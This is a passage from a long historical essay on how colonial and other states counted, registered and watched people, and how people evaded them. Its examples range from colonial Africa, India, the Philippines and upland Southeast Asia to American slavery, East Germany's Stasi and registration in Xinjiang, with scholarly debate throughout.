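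That number is less exact than it looks, because it contains at least three errors. If the true average was 3.5 people per taxpayer rather than four, the total is too high by more than 15,000. Each man who avoided registering lowers the total by four, so 1,000 such men would lower it by 4,000. The hundreds of names that the District Officer knew were wrongly on the register raise it again. These errors may roughly cancel out, but nobody could find out without a better count.

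Historians still use the censuses, with care. Bruce Fetter, whom Serra and Jerven cite, found that the totals for the Belgian Congo, Northern Rhodesia and Nyasaland were unreliable but that the figures were useful for studying the population's structure. Ewout Frankema and Jerven later revised the totals for Africa upwards. If they are right, the average administrator had even more people to watch than Richens's ratios suggest. Richens repeats an economist's warning that calculations based on these population figures are largely "informed guesses".

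Sometimes the government didn't care much. Colonial officials in Kenya saw the Somalis of the north-east as "less legible" than other communities. The Somalis were nomads who crossed porous borders, but officials also thought the region had little economic potential and gave it low political priority. A chapter on African statistics, *Seeing Like an African State in the Twentieth Century* (2022), treats these statistics as evidence of what states cared to find out. On that reading, a gap in the Kenyan figures reflects how little the Somalis mattered to the government as well as how hard it was to count nomads.

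The incentive to hide from a census could also reverse. In Nigeria, seats in the federal parliament and shares of public money came to depend on population, so communities wanted to appear larger. Harold Smith, a former colonial civil servant, claimed that the last colonial census, in 1952, had inflated the north's figures to give it more than half the country's people, though others dispute this. Most scholars agree that people systematically inflated Nigerian census figures after independence.

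Shortly before the 1963 census, somebody in Lagos reportedly carried tombstones back to a playground that had once been a cemetery. They wanted the enumerators to think that the neighbourhood had no playground, in the hope of getting more amenities. A man told Serra this story in 2019, having heard it from his father, and nobody knows how common such tricks were. But it suggests that people who understand what a count is for can get enumerators to record too much or too little, depending on which helps them.

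### What the British stopped hearing in India

In north India the British had good informants at first but later lost touch with many of them. In *Empire and Information* (1996), the historian C. A. Bayly traced how this happened between 1780 and 1870. Roque (2016) reviews the book at length.

Earlier Indian rulers had kept networks of *harkaras*, runners and spies who brought them news, and employed scribes known as *munshis*. During its conquests, up to about 1830, the East India Company took over these networks. Bayly thinks this is why the conquest of the north Indian plains succeeded. In Nepal and Burma the British could not gain access to the local networks, and their wars there went much less well.

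The British took over Indian rulers' spies but did not gain all of the rulers' knowledge. They never understood the subtle politics of the scribes' flowery Persian style. Indian rulers also had what Bayly calls affective knowledge, which comes from sharing a religion with people and marrying into their families. Much news travelled through gossip in the bazaars or through the women who arranged marriages, and British magistrates belonged to none of these circles.

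After 1830 the British built up their own administration, which valued education and what they called useful knowledge, and gave Indian informants and their knowledge a lower place in it. The older networks went on carrying news without the British below the level of the district office. The uprising of 1857 began in the gaps between the two systems and exposed how fragile British intelligence had become. Bayly credits the electric telegraph with saving British rule. It let British officers coordinate quickly, but they could not have used it to learn what people in the bazaar were saying.

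Bayly's best-known idea is the "information panic", a wave of fear that spread among officials and settlers when they knew too little about the people around them. They feared Thugs (supposed gangs of ritual stranglers), criminal guilds, religious fanatics and people who poisoned wells. Bayly argues that these panics arose where British institutions failed to draw on what local people knew, and that the panics were a sign of weak rule. Roque finds the concept loosely defined, but the pattern it describes is plausible.

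The panics suggest that a ruler's ignorance can harm his subjects as well as protect them. A hidden transcript protects the people who share it only if the ruler doesn't notice that they are hiding something. A frightened official who does notice, but can't tell who is dangerous, may punish people who have done nothing. Roque notes that this kind of fear could lead to some of the worst colonial violence.

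India's rulers may have relied on existing networks more than most colonial rulers did. Bayly contrasted India with southern Africa, where he thought racist ideology and a larger settler community had kept colonial and indigenous information further apart.

### Surnames from a catalogue

In November 1849 the Spanish governor general of the Philippines, Narciso Clavería, ordered all Filipinos to take a surname. The Philippine Daily Inquirer's *A sense of order* dates the decree to the 21st, while *Franciscan Responses to Claveria’s Decree on Apellidos* (Cruikshank, 2021) dates it to the 23rd. Clavería wanted better census data and tax collection. The decree came with a 141-page alphabetical catalogue of surnames, and officials gave different places different parts of the alphabet. For example, most of the names beginning with R went to the town of Oas, in Albay.

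A fixed surname let an official match a person across lists and link a son to his father. The alphabetical distribution also gave a clue about where a family came from. If someone with an Oas surname turned up on another island, an official could suspect he had moved without permission.

The surnames were poor evidence of anything else about a family. *Ten things to know about the Catalogo* (The Philippine Star, 2023) explains that two people with the same surname may be unrelated, because their ancestors could have picked the same name from the same page. A Spanish-sounding surname doesn't show Spanish descent either, although many Filipinos still believe it does. The article adds that some historians think the decree caused nothing but confusion.

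Clavería also needed other people to carry out his order, since a governor in Manila could not have checked every family's new name himself. Cruikshank's study is about how Franciscan priests responded to the order. A man who left Oas could presumably give a different surname when he arrived somewhere new, unless an official there knew him or wrote to Oas to ask.

### Surveyed land

Land surveys measured land in standard units. Scott points out that villagers often used measures that suited their own purposes, such as how much land would feed a family. Two farms that were equal by this measure could have very different areas, depending on soil, rainfall and the size of the family. These measures worked well locally, but a government could not add them up across a province. A survey let it calculate the total area, and a cadastral map also showed whom to tax for each plot.

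A map of plots could still leave out much of what an official needed to know, such as the harvest and who did the work. In parts of India, the British collected land revenue through large landlords, so an official there could tax an estate without knowing much about the people who farmed it.

African land rights were especially hard to map because they often depended on a person's standing in the community and were constantly renegotiated. Richens describes how attempts to introduce individual rights to buy and sell land failed, partly because officials had already accepted that custom should govern land rights. He also cites Goldstein and Udry's study of Akwapim, in Ghana, which found that people without good political connections were more likely to lose a field while it lay fallow. The study covers a period after independence, but a colonial surveyor would have faced the same difficulty.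 He could see that a field was uncultivated, but not who had left it fallow or whether they had enough influence to get it back.

### Papers for each person

A census produces totals for groups, whereas registration creates a record of one person, who can then gain or lose by it. Papers such as the Njombe tax tickets were most useful to officials when those in different places compared them, as the District Officer tried to do when he wrote to Iringa about Zuberi bin Akilimali. An office that wrote such a letter for every man without a ticket would have had little time for other work.

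Registers also go out of date. Serra and Jerven note that people have historically expected to gain more from registering a birth than from registering a death. A register that records births but misses deaths will slowly fill with the names of dead people, even if no one is trying to deceive the government. Officials also can't use papers to learn about people who don't have any.

The quality of all these records depended on the people who filled them in, but a government with poor records could still take a great deal by force.

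### The hills of Southeast Asia

Surveyors and registrars could work only where they could travel safely and return. In *The Art of Not Being Governed*, Scott (2009) considers people who lived beyond their reach, in the uplands that run from the Central Highlands of Vietnam to north-eastern India and up into southern China. These uplands cover about 2.5 million square kilometres and have around 100 million inhabitants. Scott calls the region Zomia, a name he took from the Dutch scholar Willem van Schendel.

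Scott argues that the hill peoples were largely descended from people who, over two thousand years, had fled into the hills to escape slavery, conscription, taxes, forced labour, epidemics and war in the valley kingdoms. Most outsiders had thought of them as primitive groups whom civilisation had not yet reached. Scott thinks that they chose ways of living that kept the state away. They lived scattered over rough country, moved often, had few permanent leaders and could change their language or ethnic identity. More controversially, he suggests that doing without writing may have been part of this.

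The argument depends on how premodern states fed themselves. Scott calculates that a team of oxen pulling a cart of grain would eat the equivalent of its load within 250 kilometres on flat ground. A kingdom therefore needed many people growing food near its centre, and wet rice suited this need best. Rice grows above ground and all ripens at about the same time, so a tax collector can estimate the crop in the field and seize it at harvest. Root crops such as cassava are bulky, harder to see and quicker to spoil. Tax collectors therefore had difficulty assessing or seizing the crops of hill farmers who grew roots and moved their fields every few years.

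Most of Scott's book is about precolonial kingdoms, above all China, but European officials had the same difficulty. Stamford Raffles, a British colonial official in the early nineteenth century, complained that the people of Sumatra were "as wandering in their habits as the birds of the air". He thought nothing could be done with them until somebody brought them together under an authority.

Scott says his argument stops applying after 1945, and earlier in some places, because states by then had what he calls "distance-demolishing technologies". These include railways, all-weather roads, the telegraph and telephone, aircraft, helicopters and now information technology. They let governments reach their own borders, so hills lost most of their value as a refuge. By his dating, hill peoples kept much of their autonomy through most of the colonial period, then lost it within a few decades.

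Governments used technology to do this because they wanted secure borders and the natural resources of the hills. They also moved large numbers of loyal, land-hungry valley people uphill, a policy Scott calls engulfment.

### Were the hill peoples really fugitives?

Victor Lieberman, a historian of Burma and Southeast Asia, accepts that hill peoples shaped their own societies and that valleys and hills grew apart in early modern times, but he doubts much of the rest of Scott's argument. In *A zone of refuge in Southeast Asia* (2010), his review of the book, he writes that he searched Scott's notes for Burmese-language sources and found none. Scott cites four of the more than 10,000 royal orders in a translated collection.

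Lieberman's most damaging objection is that few documents show people moving from the lowlands to the hills. In *Zomia reconsidered* (2010), he reviewed Scott's evidence, added some of his own, and found "a rather limited record of displacement and flight" outside central Vietnam. Many of the hill minorities in Thailand, Laos and Vietnam came from China. Lieberman cites the anthropologist Jean Michaud, who found that substantial migrations from southern China into the peninsula occurred only between the 1860s and the 1890s, whereas Scott describes two thousand years of flight.

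Lieberman also questions whether distance protected people as much as Scott thought. Scott held that precolonial courts could not extract grain or labour from beyond about 300 kilometres. According to Lieberman, Burma's last dynasty brought large rice levies to its capitals from Lower Burma, 700 kilometres away. Scott does discuss water transport, which is much cheaper than carts, but Lieberman complains that Scott never accounts for it in the 300-kilometre claim.

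Borneo is a problem for the theory too. Its inland peoples also cleared and moved their fields and spoke many local languages, but no predatory lowland state surrounded them. If these habits could develop without a state to avoid, their presence in Zomia is weak evidence that people there adopted them to avoid one. People there may have farmed this way for ecological reasons and found that it also kept tax collectors away.

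Other scholars have reservations. In *To Zomia or not to Zomia*, Hickman (2013) describes a panel he organised in 2011 that tested the theory against evidence about the Hmong and the Mien, two of the highland groups. By 2013, his own doubts had grown.

Scott doesn't seem to have published a detailed reply to Lieberman, but his preface anticipates some of the criticism. He admits that the documentary record before 1500 is somewhat speculative, and says he may be wrong in some particulars while being "broadly correct". But he insists that flight from the Burmese and Thai slave-raiding states is "amply documented". Lieberman read the same notes and disagreed, and his judgement on Burma is safer because of his command of the Burmese sources. Scott's case is stronger for China, where he can point to repeated Ming and Qing campaigns against hill peoples.

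The dispute is mostly about how people came to live in the hills, and Scott's claim about what happened after 1945 doesn't depend on that. A new road could end a mountain village's autonomy just as easily whether its people had fled there or had always lived there. But Scott asserts the post-1945 claim in his preface without trying to prove it, and the rice levies Lieberman describes suggest that even before railways, distance was a weaker barrier than Scott supposed.

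The change was probably also less complete than "distance-demolishing" implies. Most of the technologies on Scott's list carry soldiers, settlers or orders. They help a government reach a village, but officials still have to find out who lives there and what they are doing. Tagliacozzo (2021), in *History, Zomia, Closure*, lists later research on the region, including a 2018 article by Bobby Anderson about "illegible peoples" in Omkoi, in north-west Thailand. Its title calls them "Zomia's vestiges".

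## How much did evasion protect people?

Colonial officials wrote far more about people who hid from them than about people who paid, so their files can make evasion look more successful than it was. A better test is to compare what a government collected with what it would have collected if everyone had complied. Economists have made that comparison for French West Africa, where the government usually got most of what it asked for.

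### The head tax in French West Africa

*Enforcing Colonial Rule* (Cogneau and Mo, 2024) compiles yearly district records on the head tax and military conscription from 1919 to 1949 for six French colonies: Senegal, Guinea, Ivory Coast, Dahomey (now Benin), French Sudan (now Mali) and Upper Volta. It leaves out Mauritania and Niger, where most people were nomads or semi-nomads, because nomads paid a cattle tax instead of the head tax and were exempt from conscription.

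The colonies' accounts recorded tax receipts, but it was harder to work out what the receipts should have been. Receipts came very close to the district administrators' forecasts, which were made by slightly adjusting the previous year's number of taxpayers. Neither figure included men who had never been on the tax rolls.

Cogneau and Mo therefore estimated the number of liable people without using the tax records. They used a demographic model to estimate how many people of each age had lived in each colony in earlier years, based on its population in 1960 and its birth and infant mortality rates in 1950 and 1960. They then multiplied the number of people old enough to owe the tax by the district's tax rate. For example, 10,000 liable people at 16 francs each (the average rate, in 1937 prices) should have produced 160,000 francs. If the district collected 136,000 francs, its compliance rate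 was 85 percent.

Compliance averaged 85 percent across districts on the middle of Cogneau and Mo's three population estimates. They conclude that receipts were above 80 percent of the expected sum even on their most cautious assumptions. That can only be true of the region as a whole, because compliance over the whole period averaged 66 percent in Dahomey and 77 percent in Senegal on the middle estimate. It averaged more than 90 percent in Guinea, Ivory Coast and Upper Volta.

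These rates are high for a government with so few officials, but they don't show that 85 percent of people paid. Usually, especially in the early years, officials worked from rolls that gave only the estimated number of taxpayers in a village and the name of its chief. The chief collected the money and kept a small share. If a man disappeared at tax time, the chief still had to hand over the village's full total, and he may have asked the man's neighbours for more. The accounts would then have shown full compliance.

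In parts of northern Nigeria the British made this sharing official. *Tax compliance under indirect rule in British Africa* (Bolt and Gardner, 2018) describes how the authorities set one sum for each village, which the men divided according to their wealth. If one man hid his cattle, the others had to pay more.

The estimates also seem to miss people who left for good. A man who moved from Upper Volta to the Gold Coast and stayed was not part of Upper Volta's population in 1960, so the calculation doesn't count him as an evader. Many people escaped French demands this way, and the compliance rates don't show how many.

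### Conscription with a fifth of the men missing

France also conscripted soldiers in its West African colonies. More than 25,000 West Africans died on the French front in the First World War, and conscription became known as the blood tax. After the war, conscripts served three years. Avoiding conscription was worth far more than avoiding the head tax, which cost an average adult about nine days' income.

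Each December or January, the district administrator and the local chiefs drew up a list of men of about twenty and summoned them to a drafting centre for a medical examination. The drafting commission accepted some volunteers among the fit men, then drew lots among the rest until it reached the district's target.

On average, 19 percent of the men on the lists didn't come. Yet the average district recruited 99.4 percent of its target, and fewer than one in twenty districts fell below 97 percent in a given year.

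The targets were easy to meet because they were low. An average district listed about 2,500 men and needed fewer than 150. The commissions rejected about three-quarters of the men who came and usually still had enough. When a target went up, the commission usually drew more lots. Among 903 yearly district records, Cogneau and Mo found only 17 cases in which it could not meet a higher target that way. In those cases, it lowered the fitness standard and took more volunteers.

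By a rough calculation, a man who stayed away was less than a third as likely to be conscripted as one who came. In an average district, about 500 men were absent each year, and the authorities recaptured and conscripted seven or eight earlier absentees, or roughly one for every 66 missing. Of the 2,000 or so men who came, the lottery sent about 111 into the army, or one in 18. But a man who stayed away remained eligible until he was 28 and might have to keep hiding.

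A man who stayed away made his neighbours more likely to be conscripted. Suppose that a district lists 2,500 men, that 23 percent are fit to serve and that the army needs 146 recruits. If everyone comes, there are 575 fit men and each has a 25 percent chance of having to serve. If 500 stay away, the army still takes 146 men, but from only 460 who are fit, so each man's chance rises to 32 percent. (This ignores volunteers and assumes that the absent men are as healthy as the others.)

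The government could meet its targets for men with little information, because it set them roughly in proportion to a coarse population count and didn't care which men it got. Absenteeism could have prevented this only if the government had wanted nearly every fit man in the district.

### Tax relief in Burma

Scott once argued, in *The Moral Economy of the Peasant* (1976), that colonial taxpayers had very little room to evade, because land surveys, censuses and tax rolls tracked them ever more closely and colonial governments had grown too expensive to be lenient. One of his main examples was British Burma during the Great Depression. Adas disagreed, pointing to large reductions in the land tax. Brown (1999), in *Tax Remission and Tax Burden in Rural Lower Burma*, checked both accounts against the government's revenue reports.

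Landowners in Lower Burma paid a land tax. Most men between 18 and 60 also owed a head tax of 5 rupees a year if married and half that if single. For a married labourer, 5 rupees was about a month's food and shelter. The price of rice collapsed in the last months of 1930, and farmers in Tharrawaddy district petitioned to have the head tax reduced or postponed. The acting governor refused on 21 December. The Hsaya San rebellion, the largest Burmese revolt of the period, broke out in Tharrawaddy the next day.

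Scott thought that the head tax had set off the rebellion and that the government rarely granted any relief. Brown found that Scott was wrong about relief over the Depression as a whole. The government cut the head tax by a quarter for 1931/32. It began cutting the land tax in some districts in early 1931 and extended the cuts to the whole rice delta in 1932/33. But Scott was right about the weeks before the rebellion, when rice prices were plunging and the government refused to grant relief.

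Brown doubts that the revolt won the land tax cuts, even though the government announced that it was considering them less than two weeks after the revolt began. A standing rule allowed lower rates when crop prices fell below those assumed in the last survey, and by then prices had fallen that far in several districts. Brown also notes that the government never publicly accepted that the rebellion had significant economic causes. This is weaker evidence, because the government would have encouraged more rebels by admitting that it had yielded.

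Before any substantial relief arrived, many people didn't pay. Unpaid land tax in Tharrawaddy rose from 0.2 percent of the amount due in 1929/30 to 15.5 percent in 1930/31. In Pegu district it stayed between 15 and 21 percent for four years. The government had surveyed these landowners' land and recorded what each of them owed, so they were not hiding. In 1931 the government told its officers to sell land for unpaid tax only when the owner was plainly defiant.

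The tax relief was still much smaller than what farmers lost when the price of rice fell. In Hanthawaddy district the land tax fell from 3.70 rupees an acre in 1930/31 to 3.12 rupees two years later. A hundred baskets of unhusked rice had sold for 150 rupees or more before the crisis, but for about 65 by May 1931, and the price later fell further. At the old price, a farmer had to sell about two and a half baskets to pay the tax on an acre. At the May 1931 price, the farmer had to sell nearly five to pay even the reduced tax.

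### What the ruler's ignorance cost

Officials in Lower Burma assessed the land tax every year on the area under cultivation. A farmer who lost at least a third of his normal crop, for example in a flood, was ordinarily entitled to a proportional reduction. The system required detailed land records and a large staff. The surveys made it hard to hide a field, but they also let a farmer prove that he had lost his harvest.

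Farmers in French West Africa had no such protection. In 1938 a severe drought hit 13 of the 88 districts Cogneau and Mo studied, in French Sudan and northern Dahomey. These districts were among the poorest and had always paid lower tax rates, but their rates didn't fall further relative to other districts' after the drought. Districts that grew export crops also got no special relief when prices collapsed in the Depression.

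The French governors may have known about the drought, since a district administrator must have noticed that the harvest had failed. Cogneau and Mo found no sign that bad weather led to protests, and they suggest this could explain why the authorities seemed indifferent. A government with better records could have given relief to the right districts, but it would still have needed a reason to do so.

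Bad population estimates could themselves harm people. For a few years before the Second World War, tax receipts in Guinea and Upper Volta appear to exceed what the entire liable population should have paid. Some of this may be measurement error, but Cogneau and Mo think it more likely that administrators overestimated village populations and demanded too much from the chiefs. If so, residents paid extra to cover the tax assessed on people who did not exist.

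Open protest may have done more than hiding to restrain the French. A 10 percent rise in the head tax increased the chance of a tax protest in a district by about one percentage point, compared with an average chance of 8 percent. In 1933 more than a fifth of districts had tax protests, and fewer people were paying. The governors then held rates roughly steady for several years. Nobody can separate the effect of the protests from that of the lost revenue, and the protest records are rough because they come from the governors' own reports and cover only every third or fourth year. By contrast, men who evaded the draft did the governors almost no harm, and the governors took little account of local conditions when setting recruitment targets.

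### Three reasons why an act went unpunished

An act of evasion can go unpunished because the ruler doesn't see it, because he wants to punish it but doing so would take too many resources, or because he could easily punish it but it doesn't matter to him. The last two are both forms of toleration, but the difference matters because the resources needed to punish evasion can change while the ruler's attitude stays the same.

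The table sorts some of the cases by the reason that seems to have mattered most. The sorting is a reconstruction, and several cases had more than one reason.

| Case | Main reason it went unpunished | What closer watching alone would probably have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Forging chalk marks on Mozambican sugar estates | Unseen | Overseers would have caught most of it |
| Njombe men "gone to Mbeya" | Unseen, because officials could not tell who had really left | A record of journeys would have exposed many of them |
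| Men absent from the draft in French West Africa | Too costly: officials had lists of names but needed few recruits | Not much, unless it also made the men easy to catch |
| The mountain community near Meloco | Too costly: the Portuguese attacked it and failed | Almost nothing |
| The unpaid tithe in Kedah | Cost and indifference together | Little, unless prosecution also became cheaper |
| Land tax arrears in Burma | Cost and indifference together: officers had orders to go easy | Almost nothing, since officials already knew who owed what |

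Bolt and Gardner describe the classic economic model of tax evasion, in which a person weighs what he would gain by not paying against the punishment he risks. His chance of being punished is the chance that officials notice him multiplied by the chance that they punish him once they have. If officials notice one evader in five and punish half of those they notice, he faces a one in ten chance of punishment. Perfect surveillance would raise that to one in two. But if officials punish only one in fifty of those they notice, perfect surveillance would raise his risk to just one in fifty.

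Bolt and Gardner add that modern taxpayers pay more often than this model predicts. Researchers have suggested that people pay because they get services in return or because they fear their neighbours' disapproval. Services probably gave people less reason to pay in colonial Africa. In 1935 a taxpayers' association in Kenya complained that about £250,000 a year left its province in taxes and that very little came back.

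Better surveillance directly affects only the chance of being noticed, but it can indirectly make punishment easier, since part of punishing someone is finding him and proving what he did. In Mozambique the authorities regrouped cotton fields along tracks so that overseers could check many growers at once. *Proletarianisation, Agency and Changing Rural Livelihoods* (O'Laughlin 2001) reports that overseers in one district of Zambezia sat in trees to spot anyone who was absent or slow. Women got up earlier and finished later so that they could also tend their food crops. Cotton yields stayed low in many areas, which O'Laughlin attributes partly to women managing to hold back some of their labour. Exhausted soil may also have kept yields low, because growers had to plant cotton on the same land year after year.

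A woman from Cabo Delgado, in northern Mozambique, told Isaacman that chiefs, overseers and police who understood the women's mocking work songs often ignored them as long as the women kept working. These listeners already knew what the songs meant, so a translator would have made no difference.

A state's indifference can also become expensive. Tassadiq, in *From the Archives*, gives a recent example from Lahore, Pakistan, where the state let illegal settlements stand for decades. By the time it wanted some of the land for a mass transit line, so many people lived there that it had to pay them substantial compensation to leave. In other cases, courts have given long-standing settlers ownership of the land. The settlers gained a good deal by living there openly while nobody objected.

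### Was it resistance or survival?

Much of the scholarly criticism of Scott concerns what these acts meant. Ortner (1995), in *Resistance and the Problem of Ethnographic Refusal*, asks whether a poor man who steals from a rich man is resisting him or just trying to survive. She cites the anthropologist Brian Fegan, who held that an act isn't resistance unless the person has a fairly conscious intention to resist. Many of the men Fegan talked to in the Philippines told him privately that they disliked both stealing from their landlord and working for him as guards, but did these things because they had children to feed.

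Ortner keeps the word "resistance" but thinks people often have mixed feelings about resisting, partly because those in power may have something to offer them. Her point fits the taxpayers of Njombe, whose motives are just as unclear.

Scott's definition requires intent but not principle, so it already covers people who acted out of hunger. *Everyday forms of resistance in theory and practice*, a later assessment of his work, says one of his central moves was to hold that "principled motives do not matter much". A farmer who hides rice to feed his family keeps it from the tax collector just as surely as one who hates the government. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the category so broad that almost any tax evasion fits, and it makes evasion a poor guide to what people thought of their rulers.

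### Romanticising the hidden space

Abu-Lughod (1990) argues in *The Romance of Resistance* that scholars, herself included, had tended to treat every act of resistance as a sign that power was failing. She proposes instead using resistance as a "diagnostic of power", meaning that we can learn how people are being controlled by looking at what they resist.

Abu-Lughod began living with the Awlad 'Ali, a Bedouin community in Egypt's Western Desert, in the late 1970s. Young men there disappeared into the desert with the herds to avoid conscription, and people discussed how to avoid taxes. One man, during a period of insanity, was terrified that the government would take him away because he had not registered a child's death. Abu-Lughod could use such cases as evidence of how far the Egyptian state had already extended its control over the Bedouin, through measures including registration, conscription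 and taxation.

In their separate quarters, Bedouin women smoked in secret and covered for each other's trips to healers. They put out their cigarettes when children ran in to warn them that men were coming. The women fiercely defended this separation of the sexes. It gave them privacy, but it was also part of the system through which older men restricted them, so it did not make them independent.

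O'Laughlin reaches a similar conclusion about Mozambique: "Evasion did not constitute escape". Workers who fled forced labour mostly found another paid job, and some tea planters poached each other's workers. At one large sugar estate in the 1950s, between 45 and 55 percent of workers were absent, and the administrator of the area that supplied them responded by having more workers beaten.

She also gives some support to the story of the roasted cotton seed. In some areas, she writes, growers parboiled their seed and left old plants in the ground to lower their yields, because low yields could show that their land was unsuitable for cotton. This worked best where the authorities recognised another cash crop or wanted the men's labour elsewhere. But it could go badly wrong. In 1951 the government of Niassa province declared that any man who produced less than 400 kilograms of cotton would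 go to work on the tea plantations.

### Who was hiding from whom?

People who shared a hidden space did not benefit from it equally. Ortner complains that studies of resistance often describe the conflict between rulers and ruled but leave out conflicts among the ruled, such as between men and women or old and young. She thinks scholars leave these out because they fear giving the rulers an excuse. The British had justified their rule in India partly by pointing to the burning of widows, so a historian who examines how Indian men treated Indian women can seem to be taking the British side.

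O'Laughlin reports the same complaint from Marxist scholars, who say that writers such as Scott overlook differences among peasants. Her own evidence from Mozambique shows why the complaint matters, because some men protected themselves from the colonial state while other people did the extra work. A man could escape forced labour by becoming a recognised commercial farmer, but to grow enough, he often made his wife and children work harder or hired poorer neighbours. Chiefs, who had also found a way to protect themselves, made people serving sentences of forced labour work in the chiefs' own fields.

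Marxists also accuse this literature of treating foot-dragging as equal to revolt. O'Laughlin thinks the criticism is fair if the aim is to explain revolutions. The anthropologist Matthew Gutmann made a related objection in *Latin American Perspectives* in 1993, arguing that Scott emphasised covert resistance at the expense of open resistance, when people in Latin America moved between the two.

Scott had complained about the opposite bias in his 1989 essay, where he observes that historians, journalists and leaders of popular movements all concentrate on open political action. An article in Waging Nonviolence, an online magazine, defends him by arguing that his critics prefer forms of protest that suit liberal countries but could be suicidal under a repressive government.

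Events in Mozambique support that defence. When a crowd at Mueda protested against the arrest of nationalist spokesmen, the administrator ordered his men to fire, and by O'Laughlin's account they killed hundreds. In 1961 police killed fifteen tea workers who had demonstrated for higher pay. The defence is weaker for French West Africa, where governors became more cautious about raising taxes after protests. Whether hiding was wiser than complaining seems to have depended a good deal on the government.

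The totals from French West Africa are consistent with Scott's own modest estimate of what everyday resistance achieves, but harder to reconcile with the larger claims that some admirers read into his work.

### Can power change what people think?

The political theorist Timothy Mitchell raised a deeper objection in 1990, arguing that Scott imagines power as something that constrains behaviour from outside while leaving minds free. According to Mitchell, power also shapes what people want and take for granted, including their sense of having a private self that power does not reach. If he is right, people can be unobserved and still think largely as their rulers would like.

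Marxists had long made a version of this claim. Antonio Gramsci, an Italian communist, used the word hegemony for rule by consent, in which the ruled have come to see the existing order as natural. Tassadiq explains that Scott used the hidden transcript to reply to this tradition. The more the hidden transcript differs from the public one, the less the ruled have accepted their rulers' ideas.

The hidden transcript is good evidence against the claim that peasants believed whatever their rulers told them. It is weaker evidence against Mitchell's argument, because people can mock a landlord in private without imagining a village with no landlords. Scott tried to answer this point in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* by noting that subordinate people have often imagined a world turned upside down, in which the poor rule the rich, even when they had never seen one.

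But Scott thought that people might really come to accept their own subordination if their rulers isolated them from each other and watched them so closely that they had nowhere to talk freely. He had in mind rare extremes such as prison camps.

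## What happened where surveillance was closest?

In the fourth chapter of *Domination and the Arts of Resistance*, Scott argues that a ruler can prevent a hidden transcript from forming only by both isolating people from each other and watching them constantly. His examples are a few prisons and thought-reform camps.

People can be watched without being isolated from each other, and the reverse is also possible. Prisoners who share a cell can know what each other think even if guards watch them all day, while two neighbours who suspect each other of informing may keep quiet even with no policeman nearby. Colonial governments could seldom watch or isolate more than a few people at once. Slaveholders in the United States, the East German secret police and the Chinese authorities in Xinjiang came closer to doing so on a large scale.

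### Slave quarters

On many American plantations the owner or his overseer lived within sight of the slave cabins, knew the people in them by name and could search the cabins at any hour. White patrols stopped people on the roads at night and whipped those who had no pass.

Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838, described in his *Narrative* (1845) how surveillance affected what slaves said. A planter called Colonel Lloyd owned so many people that some of them did not know his face. He met one of them on the road and asked whether his master treated him well. The man, not recognizing him, said no. A few weeks later Lloyd sold him to a trader from Georgia. Douglass adds that some owners sent spies among their slaves to learn what they thought, and that slaves almost always told strangers they were contented. Visitors who believed them would have been misled about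 what slaves thought of slavery.

People talked more freely in the cabins at night and in the woods. After Nat Turner's rebellion in 1831, Virginia made it illegal for Black people to preach, but enslaved people there and elsewhere kept holding secret prayer meetings. Many former slaves remembered turning an iron pot upside down by the door to catch their voices. A pot can't have absorbed much sound, so distance and lookouts probably protected them better.

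Some speech was safe even in front of an overseer. Douglass later explained that when he and his friends sang about reaching Canaan, they meant the North. The overseers on the Mozambican sugar estates didn't know the language of the songs they heard, but a Maryland slaveholder understood every word and could still take the song for a hymn. *Analyzing peasant consciousness* lists the Brer Rabbit stories among the literary works in which Scott found the divide between public and hidden transcripts.

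Slaveholders largely prevented enslaved people from meeting openly or answering white people honestly, but private talk, worship and stories survived. The consequences of a mistake were very severe. White men with sticks broke up a Sabbath school where Frederick Douglass was teaching people to read. He later taught more than forty people in secret, but his first plan to escape, in 1836, failed because someone informed on the group. The men who had planned it with him agreed on who the informer was.

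Slaveholders could watch enslaved people closely but could not isolate them from each other without losing the cotton crop. Enslaved people worked in gangs, cooked for each other and raised children together.

Most of this evidence comes from people who were unusually able to give it. Douglass could publish because he had escaped. Many of the other accounts come from 1930s interviews with elderly people who had been children under slavery. The interviewers were often white, and some interviewees may have given the polite answers that Douglass described ninety years earlier.

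### East Germany

By 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, had about 91,000 full-time staff and at least 170,000 informants in a country of about 16 million people. It had one full-time employee for roughly every 180 people, which relative to population was about a hundred times the number of administrators in colonial Kenya. This slightly overstates the difference, because some Stasi staff guarded buildings or spied abroad, but no colonial government had a comparable agency.

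Slaves usually knew who the overseer was, but East Germans could rarely be sure who was informing on them, because the informants were colleagues, fellow students and friends. The dissident Vera Wollenberger learned after reunification that her husband had been reporting on her.

East Germans still talked to each other. Günter Gaus, a journalist who had been West Germany's representative in East Berlin, called East Germany a "niche society" because people withdrew into families, garden plots and small circles of friends. Protestant churches gave peace and environmental groups somewhere to meet. The Stasi recruited informants in these groups and knew a good deal about them, but it did not stop them. Prayer meetings at Leipzig's Nikolaikirche church grew into the mass demonstrations of autumn 1989. The government had plenty of information by then, but it had lost Soviet backing and the will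 to act, and it did not dare to shoot.

The damage to people's trust in each other outlasted the East German state. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch studied it in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), using the number of Stasi informants per head in each county to measure surveillance. They compared similar counties on either side of a district border, because the Stasi may have recruited more informants in places that were already different. Its district headquarters had considerable freedom over recruitment, so these counties could have different numbers of informants. The economists found that people in the more heavily watched counties trusted others less after reunification and took less part in social life. Those counties also had higher unemployment and lost more people to migration through the 1990s and 2000s.

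The surveys date from after the Stasi was gone, when people could ask to read their files. Some of the distrust may therefore have come from learning that a friend had informed on them, rather than from years of wondering who might be an informer. Either way, East Germans seem to have kept their hidden transcript by sharing it with fewer people, though some of those people were informers.

### Hiding at home in Ürümchi

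Xinjiang, in north-west China, is the homeland of about 12 million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language. Many of them consider its Chinese name, which means "new frontier", colonial. The American geographer Tynen (2019), in *Uneven State Territorialization*, also analyses Chinese rule there as colonial. Tynen did fieldwork in the regional capital, Ürümchi, between 2014 and 2017, and so was there just before mass internment and when it began.

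Each neighbourhood had an office, the *shequ*, that registered residents and inspected their homes. Uyghurs from the countryside needed permission to live in the city, and many lacked it. In July 2016 Tynen was visiting a family when an official knocked. The mother, whom Tynen calls Munewwer, told him three people lived there. He scanned a code, reminded her to register any guests and left without coming in. Munewwer's baby, born outside the family-planning rules, was in the next room with a grandmother who had not registered. Munewwer laughed and thanked God that the baby hadn't cried.

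Six other people told Tynen that they had not registered either. When an official knocked, they sat quietly or went into a back room. Friends tapped three times with one knuckle. Tynen learned this after she pounded on a neighbour's door and frightened the family inside. Her neighbours described the soft knock as good manners, but they could also tell from it that the police were not outside.
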